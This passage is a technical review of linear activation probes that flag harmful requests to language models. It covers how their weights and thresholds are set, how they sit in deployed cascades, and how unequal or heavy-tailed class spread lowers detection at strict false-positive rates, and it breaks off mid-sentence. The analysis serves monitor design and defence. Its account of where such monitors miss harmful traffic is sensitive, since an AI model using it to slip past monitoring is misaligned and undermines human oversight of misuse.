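# Does Unequal Spread of Activations Undermine Linear Monitors for Harmful Requests?

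## What does a linear monitor measure, and where does spread come in?

A linear monitor is a small classifier that screens requests to a large language model for signs of harm. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The monitor multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and flags the request when the sum passes a threshold. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have run activation-based classifiers on live traffic to help defend against misuse, and Anthropic's is linear.

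A linear monitor's weights depend mainly on how the average harmful activation differs from the average benign one. The two groups can also differ in spread, with one scattered more widely around its average than the other, but a weighted sum has no separate term for spread. Whether this matters in practice depends on how the activations of real requests are spread and how strict the monitor's threshold has to be.

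### Activations, layers and pooling

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation, which is usually several thousand numbers long. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the most common version, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to the chosen layer. Attention blocks carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a request reflects much more than the final word.

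The developer has to pick a layer, often one in the middle of the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used activations from a middle layer. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer slightly before the halfway point in three open models, then tried ten depths and found that their choice came within 0.004 of the best one's AUROC (a measure of separation, explained below). Developers can instead use every layer at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector, and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

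A request of n tokens yields n activations per layer, but a monitor must produce one score. It can use only the last token's activation or average over all tokens, which is called mean pooling. With mean pooling, a linear monitor gives the same score whether it averages the activations and then applies the weights, or scores each token and then averages the scores.

Neither mean pooling nor using the last token is best in every case. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations and got better results from mean pooling than from the last token, probably because the stakes depend on the whole context. But averaging can miss a short harmful passage inside a very long prompt. The mean-pooled linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed about 14% of short cyberattack requests and 99% of those in long prompts. Monitors that score a reply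 while the model is still writing it can't use the last token, so Cunningham and colleagues average the score over a sliding window of 16 tokens in training and use a running average in operation.

Pooling also affects spread directly. If activations varied independently from token to token, the average of n of them would have 1/n of the variance of a single one. Real activations are not independent across tokens, but long requests should still cluster more tightly than short ones, regardless of topic. A difference in spread between harmful and benign requests may therefore reflect only a difference in length.

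### Training a probe, and what it costs

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The developer collects requests labeled harmful or benign, runs each through the language model once, stores the activations, and fits the probe's weights to predict the labels from the activations. The language model does not change. McKenzie and colleagues needed only about 8,000 training examples, which they generated with GPT-4o.

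Linear probes are appealing because they add little computation, reusing activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion, or some twenty thousand times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the model they guarded. The later all-layer probe did better, almost matching a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 on roughly 7,000 exchanges from human attackers.

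### Three ways to choose the weights

Write x for the activation of a request and w for the list of weights. The score is

s(x) = wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and the monitor flags the request when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far along it a request lies. The boundary between flagged and unflagged requests is flat. The three common linear probes differ only in how they arrive at w.

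The simplest is the difference of means,

w = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average harmful activation and μ₀ the average benign one. It takes no account of how activations vary within each class, and a two-dimensional example shows what that can cost.

Suppose an activation had only two values. Benign requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 0), so the classes differ only in the first value. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean; let it be 4 for the first value and 1 for the second, in both classes. Covariance is the average product of the two values' deviations from their means, and it is positive when the values tend to rise and fall together. Let it be 1.6. The covariance matrix collects these numbers:

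```
Σ =  | 4.0   1.6 |
     | 1.6   1.0 |
```

The difference of means uses only the first value. Along that direction the class averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is also 2, so the classes overlap heavily. The direction (1, −1.6) separates them better. The second value carries no information about harm by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in the first value, so subtracting 1.6 times the second value removes part of that noise. The class averages stay 2 apart, while the variance of the score, wᵀΣw, falls from 4 to 1.44 and the standard deviation from 2 to 1.2.

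Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds this better direction by formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The formula comes from a model of the data in which each class is Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped in every direction. The best possible score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probability densities at x:

log p₁(x)/p₀(x) = −½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(x − μ₀) + constant

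If both classes have the same covariance matrix, the quadratic terms in x cancel, leaving the LDA score plus a constant. No score, linear or not, can then achieve a higher AUROC. If the matrices differ, the quadratic terms remain and the best boundary is curved.

LDA assumes equal covariance, but developers can still use it when the classes differ. The usual method hides the difference by pooling the two covariance matrices into a weighted average, Σ = (1 − π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁, where π is the share of harmful examples. Spread therefore affects an LDA monitor only as an average over the classes. A tight benign class and a loose harmful one can produce the same pooled matrix as two moderately loose classes, and if the means are also the same, so is w.

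Σ is also hard to estimate. For activations of 4,096 values, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far this shrinkage pulls the estimate towards equal, uncorrelated variances. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. An LDA probe can therefore do badly because its covariance estimate is poor, even when the two classes have identical spread.

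The third probe, logistic regression, skips the covariance matrix. It models the probability of harm as p(x) = σ(wᵀx + b), where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and b is a constant, and it picks w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

Here Σᵢ denotes a sum over the training examples, and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one. The last term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. Logistic regression assumes only that the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a linear function of x. This holds for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, in which case logistic regression would find the same direction as LDA given unlimited data. It also holds for many other distributions. If Gaussian classes have unequal covariance, the log-odds contain the quadratic terms above, so logistic regression finds the linear fit with the lowest loss, whose direction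 may differ from LDA's.

The penalty matters a good deal when there are thousands of dimensions and few examples, so two logistic regression probes with different penalties may be rather different monitors. Some flat boundary will usually separate the training data perfectly, and as the penalty approaches zero, the probe's boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the nearest examples of the two classes. A very heavy penalty pushes the probe's direction back towards the difference of means.

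### Thresholds when harm is rare

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more benign ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate describes a single threshold. The developer sets t so that, say, 1% of benign requests score above it, then measures the share of harmful requests that do.

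For the two-dimensional example, with Gaussian classes of equal spread, the figures come out as follows.

| Direction | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| LDA (1, −1.6) | 1.67 | 0.88 | 25% | 8% |

At the stricter threshold, the monitor misses more than nine in ten harmful requests despite its AUROC of 0.88. Real probes have the same problem to a lesser degree. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% false positives, compared with about 55% for a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, used a new training objective to raise a probe's detection rate at 1% false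 positives by more than a third, even though its AUROC was already 97.4%. They also report a version of AUROC with the false-positive axis on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the strict thresholds that deployment requires.

A monitor needs a very low false-positive rate because almost all traffic is benign. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy. That figure counts the model's outputs, and harmful requests are presumably more common, since the model refuses many of them. If we still use 10 harmful requests per 100,000 as a round number, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 benign ones. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate raises 80 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is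 correct. With the same detection rate and 0.1% false positives, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and about one flag in fourteen is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008%.

Developers set their thresholds accordingly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, but were far more lenient about false alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks.

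At such thresholds, the spread of each class matters separately. If benign scores are Gaussian, a 0.1% false-positive rate puts the threshold 3.1 benign standard deviations above the benign mean. For fixed means, the benign spread along w therefore sets the threshold, and the harmful spread along w determines how much of the harmful class lies above it. AUROC barely captures these separate effects. For Gaussian scores, it depends on the gap between the means and the sum of the two variances, so swapping the spreads of the two classes leaves it unchanged.

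### Probes in deployed systems

Frontier developers rarely rely on a probe alone. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the replies, and passes suspicious ones to a larger external classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. This arrangement is called a cascade. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the system adds roughly 1% to compute. Part of the benefit comes from combining two different kinds of classifier, because the errors of the probe and the external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers.

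In Google DeepMind's version, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and only the cases in between go to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. These findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini. However, the probe the team selected for the cascade is nonlinear because it passes activations through a small neural network and weights tokens by attention.

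OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. When one fires, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks or resumes the reply. The company trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI does not say in its description whether they are linear. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards for its next major model, Astra, build on the same system.

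A cascade changes the threshold at which a probe's errors matter. Anthropic's probe escalates about a hundred times as much traffic as the full system refuses, so a fairly long upper tail of benign scores is tolerable at this first stage. A low score on a harmful exchange is more serious, because an exchange that scores below the escalation threshold never reaches the larger classifier. After escalation, the probe's score still makes up 55% of the final weighted score, to which the strict threshold applies.

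## What does a linear monitor lose in theory when the classes differ in spread?

Unequal spread can make a linear monitor miss harmful requests in two ways. First, when the scores of benign requests vary widely, the threshold has to be higher, so more harmful requests fall below it. This affects every monitor that uses the same score, whatever the shape of its boundary. Second, the classes can differ in spread along directions where their averages are the same. A linear monitor gains almost nothing from these directions, but a quadratic monitor can gain a lot. Both effects can be calculated exactly for Gaussian classes.

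### The best score for two Gaussian classes

A Gaussian class k with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ, over d activation values, has the density

pₖ(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σₖ|^(−1/2) exp(−½(x − μₖ)ᵀΣₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ))

where |Σₖ| is the determinant of the matrix, which grows with the volume the class occupies. Taking logarithms and subtracting the benign class (0) from the harmful class (1) gives the log-likelihood ratio, the same best score as before but with its constant written out:

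L(x) = ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½ log(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a monitor that flags requests with a high L(x) has the highest possible detection rate at every false-positive rate. Multiplying out the brackets sorts L(x) into three parts:

L(x) = ½xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x + xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀) + constant

A linear monitor can represent the second part, which is a weighted sum of activation values, and its threshold absorbs the constant. It cannot represent the first part unless that part is zero for every x, which requires Σ₀⁻¹ = Σ₁⁻¹ and therefore Σ₀ = Σ₁. The weights then reduce to those of LDA. Rueda and Oommen (2001), in *On Optimal Pairwise Linear Classifiers for Normal Distributions*, treat it as well known that the best rule for Gaussian classes is linear only when the covariance matrices are equal. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) keeps the first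 part and gives each class its own covariance matrix.

The QDA boundary curves around the tighter class. If benign requests are tighter in every direction, QDA flags everything outside an ellipsoid that encloses most of them. If harmful requests are tighter, it flags everything inside an ellipsoid around them. In *StatPatternRecognition*, a description of a software package for particle physicists, Narsky (2019) gives the extreme case of two classes with the same mean and different spreads. Narsky calls the linear rule "useless" in this case, while the quadratic rule can separate the classes.

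With thousands of activation values, the first part of L(x) looks unwieldy, but a change of coordinates simplifies it. For any two covariance matrices there is a set of d directions along which the activations are uncorrelated in both classes at once. Scale each direction so that its benign variance is 1, and let rᵢ be its harmful variance. The quadratic part becomes a sum of separate contributions,

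½(1 − 1/r₁)y₁² + ½(1 − 1/r₂)y₂² + … + ½(1 − 1/r_d)y_d²

where yᵢ is the request's position along direction i. A direction with a variance ratio of 1 contributes nothing. What a quadratic monitor can gain therefore depends on how many directions have ratios far from 1, and on how well the means already separate the classes.

### Unequal spread along the monitor's own score

Suppose benign scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s₀, and harmful scores are Gaussian with mean Δ and standard deviation s₁. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one then has mean Δ and variance s₀² + s₁². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

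AUROC = Φ(Δ/√(s₀² + s₁²))

Here Φ(v) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below v. To hold the false-positive rate at a chosen level, the developer puts the threshold at z·s₀, where z is 2.33 for a rate of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The share of harmful scores above that threshold is

detection rate = Φ((Δ − z·s₀)/s₁)

Medical statisticians use the same equations, which they call the binormal model, to describe diagnostic tests. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives them in slightly different notation.

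For example, if Δ = 3 and the two variances sum to 2, AUROC is 0.983 however the variance is divided between the classes. The detection rates are as follows.

| Spread along the score | Detection at 5.5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 75% | 46% |
| Benign variance 2.3 times harmful | 92% | 63% | 20% |
| Harmful variance 2.3 times benign | 93% | 84% | 69% |

At a 0.1% false positive rate, the monitor with the wide harmful class catches more than three times as many harmful requests as the one with the wide benign class, even though both have the same AUROC and the same gap between means. The threshold explains most of the difference. It is 3.09 when the spreads are equal, 3.65 when the benign class is wider, and 2.41 when the harmful class is wider. The average harmful score is 3. A wide benign class therefore puts the threshold well above the harmful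 average, and because the harmful scores are then tightly clustered, few of them exceed it.

At 5.5%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates to a larger classifier, the three monitors perform almost equally. Above roughly 6%, the monitor with the wide benign class overtakes the one with the wide harmful class. Their curves must cross somewhere if both enclose the same area. Unequal spread along the score therefore affects the first stage of a cascade far less than a monitor used alone at 0.1%.

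### Why a second cut-off on the same score hardly helps

A quadratic rule applied to the same score would also catch 20%, so the linear boundary does not explain the fall from 46% to 20%.

On one axis, the log-likelihood ratio is a parabola, so the ideal rule has two cut-offs instead of one. Gyamfi, Brusey and colleagues (2019), in *A dynamic linear model for heteroscedastic LDA under class imbalance*, derive both and prove that only one of them can minimise the error of a rule with a single cut-off. The two lie at equal distances on either side of the parabola's turning point, which is at

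m = Δ·s₀²/(s₀² − s₁²)

When the benign class is wider, m is 5.3 and the ideal rule flags only scores between two cut-offs, which are 3.65 and 6.97 at 0.1% false positives. Scores above 6.97 have a lower likelihood ratio than any score between the cut-offs, because the harmful density falls off faster than the benign one that far out. But 6.97 is 5.9 benign standard deviations above the benign mean, and only about two benign requests in a billion score higher. Letting them through therefore frees a negligible part of the false-positive allowance of one in a thousand.

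When the harmful class has the wider spread, m is −2.3 and the ideal rule flags both very high and very low scores. At a 1% false-positive rate, the lower cut-off is −6.4, about eight harmful standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the low end catches practically no harmful requests.

A second cut-off matters only if the gap between the means is small compared with the difference between the standard deviations. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating radiologists' ratings, uses the ratio of these two quantities. When the absolute value of this ratio is below 2, a monitor with one cut-off does visibly worse than chance over part of its range. The ratio here is about 7.5. *Proper ROC models* places this below-chance stretch at strict thresholds if the benign class is wider and at very lenient ones if it is narrower. With the wide benign class of the example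 and a gap of only 0.5, one cut-off would catch 0.2% of harmful requests at 1% false positives, and two would catch 1.8%. Even with the second cut-off, the score is too weak to be worth deploying.

Unequal spread can also cause errors through the position of LDA's cut-off, and published comparisons of LDA with its alternatives often include these errors. When the classes are equally common, LDA puts the cut-off halfway between the two projected means. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Unequal Covariance Awareness for Fisher Discriminant Analysis and Its Variants in Classification*, kept the usual projection and changed only the decision rule, measuring the distance to each projected mean in units of that class's standard deviation. On a two-class heart disease dataset, this reduced the error rate from 35.4% to 29.6%, compared with 20.8% for full QDA. A monitor whose developer sets the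 threshold from the scores of real benign traffic doesn't have this problem, so error rates from such comparisons overstate how much unequal spread would harm its performance.

Nguyen and colleagues' example also shows why L(x) needs the determinant term. One class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and a new point lies at 1.4. The point is 1.4 standard deviations from the first mean and 0.8 from the second, so their rule assigns it to the second class. But at the same number of standard deviations from the mean, a wider class has a lower density. The densities at 1.4 are 0.150 for the first class and 0.145 for the second, which slightly favour the first.

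### Many directions with equal means

The result changes when the classes differ in spread across many directions. In a single direction where both classes have mean 0 and the harmful variance is 2.3 times the benign variance, harmful requests tend to lie farther from zero on either side, so distance from zero carries some information. Scoring requests by that distance gives an AUROC of (2/π)·arctan(√2.3), or 0.63, which is too low to be useful.

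With 50 independent directions of this kind, every weighted sum has the same mean in both classes, so every linear monitor has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A linear monitor can do slightly better than chance at strict thresholds, because the wider class has more members in the tail, but it still catches only 6% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate and 2% at a 0.1% rate.

The log-likelihood ratio in this example rises with the squared length of the activation vector, y₁² + … + y₅₀². In units of the benign variance, the squared length averages 50 for benign requests, with a standard deviation of 10, and 115 for harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 23. Each direction is noisy, but summing over 50 of them averages out most of the noise. The ratio of the two squared lengths follows a scaled F distribution, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. Flagging requests whose vectors exceed a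 length threshold catches 97% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate and 90% at a 0.1% rate.

If the harmful class is tighter, the monitor has to flag short vectors instead. AUROC is again 0.998, but the detection rates are 96% and 76%, so the asymmetry between the classes at strict thresholds affects quadratic monitors too.

Real classes would also differ in their means, and their variance ratio would vary with direction. Das and Geisler (2021), in *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, show how to calculate error rates in that general case. Any quadratic function of a Gaussian vector follows a generalised chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables, sometimes with an added Gaussian term. Their software computes its probabilities numerically.

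When the classes have equal means and their variances differ by the same ratio r in all d directions, AUROC is roughly Φ(½√d·log r), so small differences in spread add up across directions. The table gives the number of independent directions needed to match the separation of the single score with Δ = 3, which has an AUROC of 0.983.

| Variance ratio in each direction | Directions needed |
|---|---|
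| 2.3 | about 27 |
| 1.5 | about 110 |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 |

Activations often have several thousand dimensions, so a 10% difference in variance could in principle separate the classes well if it held independently in half of them. Plotting a linear probe's scores would not reveal such a difference. These figures optimistically assume that the developer knows both covariance matrices exactly. Gaynanova and Wang (2017), in *Sparse quadratic classification rules via linear dimension reduction*, note that QDA with estimated matrices can make more errors than a regularised linear rule even when the covariances differ.

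### The best direction for a linear monitor

A developer who stays with a linear monitor can still choose the direction w to suit the spreads. Write δ for the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀. Along w, the gap is wᵀδ and the two variances are wᵀΣ₀w and wᵀΣ₁w, so the formula for AUROC becomes

AUROC(w) = Φ(wᵀδ/√(wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w))

LDA maximises the same ratio with a single common covariance matrix in the denominator. Putting Σ₀ + Σ₁ in its place gives the best direction for AUROC:

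w = (Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, derived this solution for doctors who combine several blood tests into one index. The highest AUROC that any linear monitor can reach on Gaussian classes is Φ(√(δᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹δ)). An LDA probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign requests pools the two covariance matrices with equal weight, so it already points in the direction that maximizes AUROC, apart from estimation error. A developer whose goal is AUROC therefore has no reason to change the probe's weights because the covariances differ.

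A strict threshold requires different weights. *On linear combinations of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* (Liu, Schisterman and Zhu, 2004) warns that Su and Liu's combination can have an unsatisfactory detection rate at the false-positive rates a user cares about. *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices* (Anderson and Bahadur, 1962) shows how to minimise one error rate while holding the other fixed. It identifies the admissible linear rules, which are those where no other linear rule lowers one error rate without raising the other.

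The form of the solution follows from the detection-rate formula. The developer wants to maximise

g = (wᵀδ − z·s₀)/s₁

where s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations along w. The quantity g is the distance from the threshold up to the harmful mean, in harmful standard deviations, and it is negative if the harmful mean lies below the threshold. Setting the gradient of g to zero gives

w = ((z/s₀)Σ₀ + (g/s₁)Σ₁)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

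The direction is again the inverse of a mix of the two covariance matrices, times the difference of means, but the mix now depends on the threshold. A stricter threshold raises z, which increases the weight on the benign covariance. If the monitor catches exactly half of the harmful requests, g is zero and the harmful covariance drops out. If it catches fewer than half, the weight on the harmful covariance is negative and the best direction has extra harmful variance, because only the upper tail of the harmful scores reaches the threshold.

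The equation has no closed-form solution because s₀, s₁ and g all depend on w, so a developer has to solve it numerically. Gyamfi, Brusey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis* that some older search procedures consider only mixes with two positive weights, and can therefore miss the best rule when one class is much rarer than the other. The paper's algorithm minimises the overall error rate and was more accurate than LDA on data with unequal covariance.

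Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated values, each with a gap of 2.12 between the class means. The first value has a benign variance of 1.39 and a harmful variance of 0.61, and the second has these variances swapped. Equal weights maximize AUROC and give the same performance as the equal-spread monitor above, with an AUROC of 0.983 and a detection rate of 46% at 0.1% false positives. Anderson and Bahadur's solution for 0.1% false positives weights the second value, where benign requests vary less, about 2.2 times as heavily as the first. This lowers AUROC to 0.977 but raises the detection rate to 55%. At 1% false positives, the best weights raise the detection rate by only about two percentage points over equal weights.

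In this example, the benign matrix gets 97% of the weight in the mix. An LDA probe would use the same mix if 3% of its training examples were harmful and it pooled the matrices by class size. Developers commonly balance the training set, which moves the probe away from the best direction for a strict threshold and towards the best direction for AUROC.

Some medical researchers optimise for a range of thresholds instead of a single one. Hsu, Chang and Hsueh (2014), in *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis*, maximise the area under only the low-false-positive part of the ROC curve, because screening a whole population requires a very low false-positive rate. This area can have several local maxima, so they start their search from many points. Gyamfi and colleagues (2019) instead recompute the weights every time the threshold moves. When one class was rare, their method had a higher AUROC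 on two artificial and eight real datasets than LDA, earlier linear methods for unequal covariance and a linear support vector machine.

None of this is needed if one class is a scaled-up version of the other, with Σ₁ = r·Σ₀. Every mix of the two matrices is then proportional to Σ₀, so the ordinary LDA direction is best among linear rules at every threshold, as Su and Liu note. But the quadratic part of L(x) remains. With r = 2.3 and 50 directions, even a linear monitor with the best possible weights would miss nearly everything that squared length can detect.

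### Classes that are not Gaussian

For other distributions, equal covariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear monitor to be optimal. Suppose a single activation value x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 for benign requests and mean 3 for harmful ones. The variances are 1 and 9, but the log-likelihood ratio is ⅔x − log 3, which is linear in x, so a single cut-off is the best possible rule at every false-positive rate.

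Heavy tails produce the opposite case, in which the likelihood ratio doesn't reduce to a weighted sum even if both classes have the same covariance matrix. In a multivariate t distribution, a random factor stretches or shrinks each Gaussian vector, so some requests land far from the mean in every direction at once. Mean pooling could have a similar effect on activations, because short requests scatter more widely than long ones and real traffic mixes the two. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimal Combination of Elliptically Distributed Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy*, write out the likelihood ratio for this family, which is a ratio of two quadratic expressions even when the covariances are equal.

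The practical effect can be severe. For example, the single score from earlier could keep its gap of 3 and its variance of 1 in both classes, but have fairly heavy tails in both, from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.

| Shape of both classes | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.983 | 75% | 46% |
| Heavy-tailed (t, five degrees of freedom) | 0.980 | 68% | 5% |

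AUROC barely changes, but at the stricter threshold the monitor loses about nine tenths of its detections. This is worse than the drop to 20% caused by a variance ratio of 2.3, even though the spreads here are identical. The few benign requests with extreme scores raise the threshold from 3.09 to 4.57. A second cut-off helps here because very high scores are almost as likely to be benign as harmful, but even the best possible rule based on this score catches only 11% of harmful requests.

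Heavy tails also weaken the quadratic monitor. Squared length worked well in the 50-direction example because independent noise averages out across directions. A factor shared by all directions does not average out, so with the same variance ratio of 2.3 and the same five degrees of freedom, AUROC falls from 0.998 to about 0.80. No other rule can do better, because the likelihood ratio still rises with squared length. Counting directions with unequal variance can therefore greatly overstate how much a quadratic monitor would gain.

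Skewed classes are harder to analyze with formulas, but simulations give some indication of the loss. Liu, Liu and Halabi caution in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* that linear combinations chosen under Gaussian assumptions may perform much worse when those assumptions fail. Dong and colleagues tested this with four simulated markers, using a roughly symmetric distribution for patients and a skewed one for healthy controls. The two groups had similar averages, but the controls were several times more variable. The best possible AUROC was about 0.90. With 500 patients and 700 controls, the linear combination typically reached 0.63, while the quadratic rule for Gaussian classes reached 0.88 even though the data were not Gaussian. A more flexible rule that estimated the shape of the tails from the data added only about 0.01.

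## Do harmful and benign requests differ in spread inside real models?

Few researchers have measured how widely activations spread for harmful and benign requests, and their results conflict. Some found far less spread for harmful prompts than for benign ones, while others found hardly any difference. Most took the two groups from separate datasets that also differ in topic, length and phrasing, any of which can create a gap in spread by itself. In a comparison within a single collection of tweets, the difference was only weak. A linear monitor's threshold also depends on the spread along the monitor's own direction, but the published figures tend to describe total spread or spread along some other direction.

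### Total spread in Pythia and Olmo

In 2026, a hobbyist learning interpretability informally compared safe and harmful prompts in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with 24 layers. The two group means were farthest apart at layer 15, where the variance was 0.62 for safe prompts and 0.27 for harmful ones, a ratio of 2.3, as in the worked examples above. The hobbyist suggested that harmful prompts converge on a "refusal region", but nothing supports this interpretation, because Pythia's developers trained it only to predict text, not to refuse requests.

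The ratio is also hard to interpret because the safe activations were longer vectors than the harmful ones in most layers, and variance grows with the square of length. If the safe vectors were 1.5 times as long, that alone would produce a ratio of about 2.3, even if both groups had the same scatter relative to their length.

A larger exploratory study found no such gap. Maruyama and Pace examined 39 publicly released training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. They took harmful prompts from seven categories of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, with 1,000 training prompts per category, and benign prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions. At layer 15, they computed the average distance and average squared distance of each class's activations from the class mean. Both measures fell steeply early in training, and their curves were nearly identical for harmful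 and benign prompts. Maruyama and Pace noted only small offsets, such as slightly wider scatter for hate speech.

This is better evidence than the Pythia experiment because the sample is larger and the pattern recurs across categories and checkpoints. But the variance plot's logarithmic axis covers several powers of ten, so a ratio of 2.3 (about a third of one power of ten) would probably be visible, while a ratio of 1.1 would not. As the previous section showed, even a 10% difference could separate the classes if it held independently in about 2,000 directions.

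### The tight cluster of AdvBench prompts

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports the largest gap on record. Llorente-Saguer tested six variants of two Qwen models, each with less than a billion parameters. The harmful prompts were the 520 instructions of AdvBench, a standard test set, and the benign ones came from Alpaca. He took the last token's activation, found the direction along which benign activations vary most, and measured each prompt's angle to that direction. The standard deviation of the angles was 0.030 to 0.052 radians for harmful prompts and 0.183 to 0.272 for benign ones. Within each model, the benign variance was between 23 and 79 times the harmful variance.

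A difference in spread this large would matter greatly for a monitor that used the angle as its score. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model, the two means were 0.623 radians apart, and the standard deviations were 0.267 for benign prompts and 0.030 for harmful ones. If the angles were Gaussian, a single cut-off at a 1% false-positive rate would fall almost exactly on the harmful mean and catch about half of the harmful prompts. At a 0.1% rate, it would catch practically none. Two cut-offs enclosing the harmful cluster would catch about 91% at the 1% rate and 14% at the 0.1% rate. The second cut-off helps here because the gap between the means is only 2.6 times the difference between the standard deviations, compared with 7.5 times in the earlier example.

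The tight cluster probably reflects how people wrote AdvBench. Llorente-Saguer suspected that its prompts share a narrow template. Llorente-Saguer's follow-up on 12 models, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), reports that AdvBench prompts uniformly end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts typically do not, so punctuation alone nearly separates the two datasets. The original study used activations at the last token, so it largely compared activations at a full stop with activations at many different words.

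The follow-up stripped final punctuation and used the maximum score over tokens instead of the last token's score. Scores built from benign data alone stayed below an AUROC of 0.78 on every model, while the original angle score had exceeded 0.93. The test sets also changed, so punctuation may not account for the whole drop.

In an appendix to the original paper, Llorente-Saguer took the reference direction from harmful prompts instead of benign ones. New harmful prompts then looked more anomalous than benign prompts, and the paper calls the harmful distribution "diffuse". The harmful class is therefore compact when measured against the main benign axis, but not in general.

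### Comparing covariance matrices

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared the covariance matrices of two classes directly. They averaged final-layer activations over the tokens of each sentence, kept the 50 directions with the most variance, and computed

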